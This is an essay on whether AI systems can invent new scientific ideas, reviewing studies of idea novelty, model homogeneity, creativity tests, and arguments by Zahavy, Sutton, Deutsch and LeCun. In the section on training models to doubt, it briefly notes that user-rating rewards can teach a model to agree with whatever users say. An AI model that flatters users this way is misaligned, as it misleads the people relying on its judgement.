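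They also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' ratings. In 69% of the pairs of biology ideas it hadn't seen, it picked the one that the scientist thought more novel. A company could use a model like this to sort thousands of ideas, which would help find Swanson's few good links among millions of bad ones. But the model would have learned the taste of scientists today, including their preference for ideas like their own.

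### Old models in new papers

The scientists' ratings appeared in June 2026, but the ideas came from models such as GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (April 2025). Collecting thousands of ratings takes time, and models had improved a great deal by the time the results appeared. None of the 26 models could have produced the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much newer, but they also came before GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The alphaXiv experiment is the most recent and ended on 12 November 2026. However, each laboratory chose its own models, so the scores average over systems of different strengths.

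Better models will probably fix some of these failures, such as an agent forgetting its budget or ignoring a page limit, because progress on practical problems like these has been quick. It is less safe to assume that more capable models will produce a wider range of ideas, because some evidence suggests the reverse.

### A hundred good ideas that are all the same

Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas and each has a 5% chance of leading to a discovery. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If there are only four distinct ideas, each written five times, the chance falls to 19%. If all 20 are the same idea, it is 5%. The average idea is equally good in all three cases, so a judge who read only one idea from each set would notice no difference.

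Si and his colleagues ran into this in 2024. Their system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

Similar thinking also makes groups worse at prediction. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their combined forecast is only as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in a social science project. Readers thought the AI theories better than those of individual scientists, and the AI systems were also more willing to revise a theory when new evidence arrived. But the scientists' theories were more varied, and as a group the scientists were more accurate on certain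 predictions.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes the best-known claim that different language models give similar answers. Its main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from many different models fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined the same evidence and found more than two clusters. They also objected that the original paper used answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline for judging how similar answers to the same prompt were. Any two metaphors about time, even by different poets, will resemble each other more than either resembles advice on living cheaply. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, although the original paper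 had said that the solution would have to come from training. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

The effect is probably real but smaller than its name suggests, and users can partly avoid it, though they may not. If thousands of scientists ask the same few models roughly the same question, each may get a good answer and still end up working on the same thing as everyone else. Scientists have always followed fashions, but they also have different teachers, read different papers and remember different failures, which helps to vary their ideas.

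Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling for years, but it has risen sharply since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In medicine, the range of topics first grew and then shrank. The timing fits their explanation, but the pandemic and its aftermath also changed what medical researchers worked on in those years, so AI may not be the main cause.

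### Creativity tests made for people

Psychologists have tests that could in principle compare people and models more directly. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, such as "volcano", "justice" and "hammer". Software finds the cosine between the embeddings of each pair of words, and the score is

100 × the average of (1 − cosine)

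Language models average 81.1 on this test and people average 78.4, according to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). But a short program that picks words with distant embeddings scores 94.1. Nobody would call that program creative, so a high score isn't enough to show that a machine is creative.

The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.4, used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. The words within each list were very different from one another, but the lists were much the same. Psychologists usually give the test to each person only once, so they would not notice this kind of repetition. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish between producing one answer that connects distant ideas and producing different answers on repeated attempts. None of the tests they examined significantly predicted how well a model would do at producing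 different answers.

In another test, the Remote Associates Test, the task is to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Models that do well on this test also tend to write better stories, but the link disappears once one accounts for their general capability. The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing, and no test predicted everything well.

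These tests don't predict human creativity very well either. Scores on the Divergent Association Task have correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on another test, in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Meta-analyses have found that scores on that second test have a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's self-reported creative achievements, so they account for about 4% of the variation in those achievements. We can therefore infer very little from a model's score about whether it could have a good scientific idea.

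Schapiro and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to repeat themselves more. On a benchmark based on *Artificial Hivemind*, which measures how much a model repeats itself when asked the same open-ended question again, variety had a correlation of −0.59 with scores on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. On a second benchmark, the correlation was −0.32. Developers may be training capable models to give the single best answer, which is what most users want. The result doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning models produce a wider range of hypotheses, because that study compared different models with each other, while this one compared each model's answers with one another.

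None of this measures transformational creativity, which Boden defines as changing the conceptual space. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a large set of creativity tests for language models, found that the best models are competitive with people at generating ideas and creative writing, but it lists transformation among what remains harder to assess. Shahhosseini and colleagues concluded from their survey that current methods for generating scientific ideas mostly combine and explore, and that transformation is "still elusive".

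Transformational ideas are hard to test for, partly because whoever writes a test has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like, and a transformational idea changes what counts as one. An examiner could instead change a rule and see whether a model works out the consequences, but then the examiner has supplied the transformation. The remaining option is to let the model change anything and have experts judge the result, which brings back the problem of judges who prefer ideas like their own.

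## Is something missing that more scale would not supply?

Most AI results so far answer questions that people posed, and in the boldest physics results the central ideas probably came from people too. More scale, meaning larger models, more data, longer reinforcement learning and more computing time for each problem, might change that. Several prominent researchers think it won't be enough, because current methods lack something that invention requires. They disagree about what is missing, and some of their proposed remedies contradict each other.

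### Relativity without an error signal

The most detailed argument comes from Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*. Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind and contributed to AlphaProof, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Each takes two out of a rule, a case and a result, and infers the third. Peirce used a bag of beans as his example:

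- Deduction infers the result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so they are white.
- Induction infers the rule. These beans came from the bag and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction infers the case. All the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Zahavy then argues in four steps:

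1. Induction learns from data, and mostly from data that the current theory gets wrong. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, so a system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct.
2. Deduction needs premises, and the equivalence principle was a premise.
3. Einstein therefore reached the principle by abduction, which he did by imagining what an accelerating or falling observer would feel.
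4. Language models handle the words of physics without any such experience, so they can't make the same jump.

He thinks a current model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's principles, but could not have come up with the principles.

The first step is right about the data, but Newton's gravity also conflicted with special relativity, which was another kind of error to find. Zahavy accepts that a contradiction between theories motivated Einstein, and that an AI searching the literature could plausibly flag one. Einstein also had a small error to work with from the beginning, in Mercury's orbit, although it gave him little idea of what to change. Zahavy says physicists did not consider the orbit important, but Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht in December 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain it.

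Zahavy also concedes that an AI could use deduction to find a mistaken assumption, by trying different subsets of the seven principles he lists behind general relativity. Seven principles have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, so the search would have been quick, and it might have saved Einstein two years. But it could not have produced a principle that wasn't already on the list.

The fourth step is the weakest. If someone lets go of a marble and a bowling ball in an accelerating lift, both keep the speed they had, and the floor catches up with them at the same moment. This follows from Newton's laws, so a model can work it out in words or with a few lines of code. Einstein's contribution was to decide that the match with gravity was not a coincidence. Every other physicist had also felt gravity without arriving at the equivalence principle. Zahavy quotes Einstein as saying that words seemed to play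 no part in his thinking, which is good evidence of how he worked but doesn't show that everyone has to work that way.

Zahavy limits his remedy to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need a different kind of simulation, so the proofs of 2026 don't directly refute him.

### Is abduction search plus evaluation?

In the bean example, the rule is already known and only the case is missing. The same is true when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Developers can use an ordinary verifier to train a model to make such inferences. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues gave a language model three kinds of programming exercise. It had to predict a program's output from its input (which they called deduction), write a program that fitted some examples (induction), or find an input that would produce a given output (abduction). Software checked the answers by running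 the programs. A search with an evaluator is enough for abduction of this kind.

Zahavy himself says that the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because they give too few examples to find statistical patterns and no instructions to reason from. Those puzzles lack only the physical side of Einstein's thought experiment. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the harder ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence that models can now make at least small leaps.

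The equivalence principle was different because it was a new rule. Franceschelli and Musolesi call inventing such a rule creative abduction, and doubt that language-model agents can do it. An agent can now write its own tools instead of relying only on those its developers imagined. But a model of human language still writes them, so in their view the agent fills gaps in the existing space rather than transforming it.

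That conclusion seems too strong. A language model can still produce unusual text, though with low probability, and training or a long search can make up for that. Franceschelli and Musolesi also say that a product can be creative even when every step towards it was standard. Non-Euclidean geometry is arguably an example. Mathematicians had long tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by the standard method of assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. The radical step was to stop expecting a contradiction and take the results seriously.

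Peirce also wrote out abduction as an argument. We observe a surprising fact, *C*. If *A* were true, *C* would be expected. So there is reason to suspect that *A* is true. This is a way to evaluate *A*, but someone has to think of *A* first. One commenter in *Creative blocks*, an online discussion of an essay by the physicist David Deutsch, argued that finding *A* must be some form of search because there is no shortcut. That is probably right, but it leaves open what the search should aim for.

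### Sutton's missing evaluator

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks evaluation is the missing part. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which is also how AlphaEvolve works. Generative AI that only imitates examples can produce variations but can't evaluate them. Sutton compared its output to a research paper with some good parts and some novel parts, but none that are both.

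Sutton's argument is much narrower than its headline suggests, because it is aimed at models that don't evaluate their output while they run. He says that systems that do, such as AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, can make true discoveries. A model that searches for a proof and checks it in Lean does more than imitate, so the mathematical results of 2026 support Sutton's account of discovery.

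AlphaFold, one of Sutton's examples, fits his argument badly because it learned mainly from protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories, and it doesn't propose many shapes and test each one against nature. If its predictions count as discoveries, imitating known examples can lead to discoveries. Sutton could reply that AlphaFold estimates how reliable its predictions are and that scientists do the remaining tests, but people can test a chatbot's ideas too.

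A model trained by imitation can also outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on chess games between players rated up to 1,000, roughly beginners. When they had it choose its most probable move almost every time, it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so picking the most popular move removes many of them without any evaluator. But this improvement comes from averaging, which is close to the opposite of proposing something nobody had thought of.

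Sutton's argument is more persuasive where no good test exists, as with inventing a new game or theory. He wants to automate all three steps, but The Decoder notes that it is an open question how far his scheme extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

### Deutsch and the search without an objective

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, objects to the evaluator itself. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people form theories by guessing explanations and then criticising them, not by extracting theories from data. On this view, statistical updating can choose between existing guesses but can't produce a new one.

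Deutsch agrees that thinking is a search through a vast space of ideas. But he says the search has no predetermined objective, because objectives are also ideas, and people create and revise them as they go. In a 2025 interview, Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, he gave the example of a gardener who decides what the garden should be while working on it. Engineers improved chess programs by confining them to moves that lead towards winning. A general intelligence could instead play for the most interesting position or invent another game. Deutsch concludes that developers will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

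He told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, but that their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI.

In Deutsch's view, one guess is better than another if it is harder to vary. A myth that blames winter on a goddess's sadness would work just as well with a different god, but changing the tilt of the Earth's axis would ruin the explanation of the seasons. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) proposes that the brain has one learning system that resembles deep learning and another that produces hard-to-vary explanations, and that AGI requires the second. A program could apply part of this criterion by changing each piece of a theory and checking whether the theory still fits the observations. The imaginary planet Vulcan, proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, would do badly because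 its supporters could adjust its mass and orbit. General relativity would do well because its prediction for Mercury has nothing to adjust. Deutsch's criterion might therefore serve as an evaluator, at least in physics.

The best objection to Deutsch's conclusion about training comes from his own account of human evolution. Natural selection has one fixed standard, reproduction. Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it helped people learn complicated customs from each other, and that for hundreds of thousands of years they used it for little else. On this account, a process that had a fixed standard and rewarded imitation produced minds that could set their own goals. Deutsch also considers evolving an AGI in a simulated world. He objects that this would cause enormous suffering and might produce a static culture, not that it couldn't work.

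He could reply that humans imitate differently from language models. A child hears relatively few examples and has to guess what the speaker is trying to do, while a model trains on trillions of tokens and may never need to guess. This difference is real, but it concerns how the training works, not whether it has an objective.

Deutsch also expects the first sign of progress to be a theory of what general intelligence is, not a surprising machine. But engineers have often built working machines before anyone had a theory to explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

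Sutton's and Deutsch's objections conflict, so at most one of them can be right about what to build next. Sutton wants agents that learn from reward throughout their lives, while Deutsch writes that a stream of external rewards would be "poison" to a creative program.

The quantum gravity test that Deutsch accepted also requires the model to explain why it chose that problem, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A model given the problem by its developers would fail that requirement, however good its equations were.

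### Trained to answer

Wolf recalls in *The Einstein AI model* that he was a top student who could predict exam questions, but found when he began a doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks companies are building the same kind of student. They test their models with difficult questions that have known answers, but, in his view, breakthroughs come from people who ask whether the textbook is wrong. In an interview reported in Nolan's (2025) *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*, he added that models predict the most likely continuation, while the most interesting one is what matters in science and art.

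Some of Wolf's history is shaky. He says Copernicus went against all the knowledge of his time, but Copernicus's own preface names ancient writers who thought the Earth moved. The idea was already in his reading, the equivalent of a model's training data, though nearly everyone had ignored it. Einstein did fail an entrance exam, but he was 16, about two years younger than usual, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Good students also sometimes become revolutionary scientists, as James Clerk Maxwell did after coming second in Cambridge's notoriously hard mathematics exam.

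Wolf also told Nolan that the answer is often quite obvious once someone has asked the question. The Riemann hypothesis was an exception, because mathematicians could not settle it for 167 years.

Part of his argument is out of date. In early 2025 he wrote that language models hadn't produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but the unit distance disproof did that a year later. He also predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but said this wouldn't count as a paradigm shift in mathematics, which would require a connection between fields that opens up a new area of research. No AI result has clearly made such a connection.

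Whether models can learn to doubt depends on what their training rewards. User ratings tend to reward agreement, which can teach a model to agree with whatever users say. Training with a proof checker rewards a disproof as readily as a proof. The reported algorithm against the exponential time hypothesis and OpenAI's value of 9/4 for matrix multiplication both contradicted what many experts believed, and presumably most of the models' training data. So models can contradict their training data when a verifier supports them, but they haven't shown doubt about something nobody asked them to check.

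It is also easy to train a model to disagree with textbooks, but it would nearly always be wrong. A useful sceptic has to know which claims to doubt, as two of Le Verrier's predictions show. He trusted Newton's theory of gravity and explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by predicting an unseen planet, Neptune, which astronomers then found. He explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist, and general relativity later explained the anomaly by replacing Newton's theory.

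### The case for more of the same

People who expect scale and training to suffice can point out that predictions about what models can't do have often been wrong. Zahavy's paper bases its doubts partly on 2024 studies in which language models struggled with basic arithmetic, yet by November 2026 models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sutton himself wrote the most influential essay on this pattern, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on built-in human insight.

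Current training methods could plausibly teach a system to invent concepts. The training text contains lab notebooks, letters and arguments as well as finished theories, so a model can learn how inventors work. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever leads to success, and developers keep extending it to longer projects. A months-long project involves many small decisions about which question to pursue. A system that got good at those might also get good at the larger ones, without any new component.

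More computing power would produce more theories, but not more of the reliable verdicts needed to reward a model for good ones. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and the rules determined the winner of each. If a company paid 1,000 experts to judge one proposed theory a week each, it would get about 50,000 verdicts a year, and many would be wrong because experts disagree and prefer ideas like their own. This is a stronger objection to scale than the claim that a model can't produce the right idea at all.

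The record of predictions is also hard to interpret. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said top scientists reported that o3 and a smaller model produced "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) quotes him and warns that experts may not agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that such claims often can't be disproved, because outsiders can't search the training data, companies keep changing the models, and papers leave out the conversations between researchers and the AI. The claim that models can't invent is also impossible to refute if sceptics can attribute every success to something hidden in the training data.

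### Models of the physical world

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a simulated world in which they can act. A video generator may show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in videos. DeepMind's Genie lets a user or an agent act inside the scene it generates. Zahavy wants later versions to follow consistent physics, so that an AI could cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, wants world models for a more general reason. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. A system could use one to run virtual experiments or to work backwards from a goal to the actions that would reach it.

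He thinks science depends on ignoring the right details. Describing every molecule in a litre of air would take six numbers per molecule, about 10²³ in all. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, uses none of them and predicts the pressure from the volume, the amount of gas and the temperature. Similarly, the backward motion of some planets is puzzling until one describes both them and the Earth as orbiting the Sun.

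LeCun's method, called JEPA, tries to learn such descriptions. An encoder, *E*, turns what the system sees into a shorter list of numbers. A predictor, *P*, then tries to predict the next list. For a present scene *x*, an action *a* and the scene that follows, *y*, training reduces

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The encoder can drop anything unpredictable, such as the motion of individual leaves. But it could also turn every scene into zeros, which would make the error zero and the description useless. Developers need extra measures to prevent this.

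This proposal comes closest to a machine for making concepts, since temperature is the kind of summary it is meant to find. The results so far are more modest. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. In 2025 it reported that robot arms using the model could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new settings 65% to 80% of the time. That is good evidence of planning, but nobody has reported that the model's internal numbers contain a concept scientists didn't already have, and it would be hard to tell if they did.

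It is also unclear whether language models lack a world model. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel said that predicting so much human text must require one, and that language models have the best world models in AI so far. Sutton disagreed because he thinks imitating what people say is different from understanding the world. The study of simulated orbits supports Sutton a little, since its model predicted the planets' motion without finding the law behind it. But even a perfect simulation of a lift would only reproduce the match between acceleration and gravity, and someone would still have to notice that the match mattered.

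### Learning after deployment

A scientist can use a good idea in all their later work, but a language model keeps it only in its notes. Sutton's view, as Patel restates it, is that no amount of scale will let these models learn on the job, and that an architecture that could would make today's approach obsolete. Patel himself was more open to language models being the foundation for such learning. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that models need continual learning, better memory and more efficient use of the text in front of them.

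A network that simply continues training may overwrite what it knew, and it may become worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a far simpler kind of network. Resetting a few of the least-used units at regular intervals prevented the decline.

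In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Its score on questions about the passage, answered without the text, rose from 33% to 47%. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

Learning of this kind would help with long, connected work like the work that produced general relativity. It isn't obviously necessary for a single new idea, and good notes may provide much of the same benefit, as ARC-AGI-3 showed for small games. Such learning also wouldn't help a system decide what to learn.

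### Choosing questions

Zhao and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* is one of the clearest attempts to train a model to set its own questions. The same model invents programming exercises and tries to solve them. If it solves a given exercise in a fraction *s* of its attempts, it earns

1 − *s*

for having proposed it, except that an exercise it always or never solves earns nothing. One that it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. The model improved at programming and mathematics without any exercises written by people, and on average did better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of them.

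This shows that a model can choose questions of the right difficulty to train on. But the reward does not depend on whether a question is important. The model would have received no reward for posing the Riemann hypothesis, because it would never have solved it, but almost the full reward for any number of pointless puzzles. A reward for good research questions would have to cover questions that nobody can answer yet, so it would depend on a judgement of how valuable the answers would be.

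### Judging which ideas matter

One way to judge a concept is by how much it simplifies everything else. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, writes programs to solve a set of tasks and then looks for pieces that recur. It turns a recurring piece into a new named function if this reduces

the length of the library + the total length of the solutions

A definition that takes 20 symbols to write and saves five each time it is used is worth keeping after its fifth use. Starting from basic operations on lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned to express 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and formulas. It first built concepts such as vector addition, then used them to build a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance.

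Nobody told it to invent vectors, but people chose the 60 formulas, and physicists had already shown that vectors describe them well. Zahavy raises a harder problem for any method based on brevity. A great theory often looks simple only afterwards. Curved space required much new mathematics before it simplified anything, so in 1911 a program that preferred short descriptions might well have kept Newton's theory and added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. The method would have to keep a concept that made its descriptions longer for years before shortening them, without also keeping every concept that never shortens them.

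### Search without a fixed goal

Another response is to stop aiming at a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved simulated robots to find their way through a maze with misleading dead ends. When they rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze, because the robots got stuck in a dead end beside it. When they instead rewarded robots for ending up somewhere no earlier robot had, 39 of 40 runs solved it.

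In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if later ones become harder and harder to predict for an observer who stops learning today. They are learnable if studying more of them makes the next ones easier to predict. Random noise is unpredictable but not learnable, since seeing more of it doesn't help. A fixed curriculum is learnable, but it eventually runs out of novelty. By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended within Go, but a language model trained once on a fixed collection of text isn't.

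Later systems have put parts of this into practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It archives its versions, so an unpromising one can still lead to a good one later. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. But it was still working toward a fixed goal, a higher score, and could vary only how it got there.

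A robot searching only for novelty can explore nearly all of a maze, but the space of possible theories is so large that the same kind of search would mostly find new kinds of nonsense. Requiring results to be learnable as well rules out some of that nonsense, but an endless series of slightly different board games might be both novel and learnable without including one that anyone wants to play. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting, which brings back the problem of judgement.

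### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters mean very different things by words such as "AGI" and "researcher", so their dates are hard to compare. In May 2025 Hassabis said he expected AGI just after 2030, and by August 2026 he called it close at hand. His definition of AGI requires invention, so his forecast applies to invention too.

OpenAI's best-known target is to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Sam Altman stated this goal in October 2025 and admitted that the company might fail completely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the researcher as a system that could carry out larger research projects on its own.

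In the largest survey of experts, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In late 2023 they asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. The researchers also answered before models began to reason at length or prove major theorems.

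A system could meet OpenAI's target without inventing anything in the sense Hassabis means, such as a new game as good as Go or a new theory of gravity. AI research is unusually easy to automate because many of its experiments run on computers and produce a number, such as a model's error or its score on a test. An automated researcher could try thousands of changes to a training method, keep the ones that improved the number, and make models much better, while people still decided which number to improve. Most human research is like this too, and it is valuable. Automated research might also speed up invention indirectly, if the system found a way to learn continually or to judge ideas. But a forecast of when machines will do researchers' work is mainly a forecast about this kind of research.
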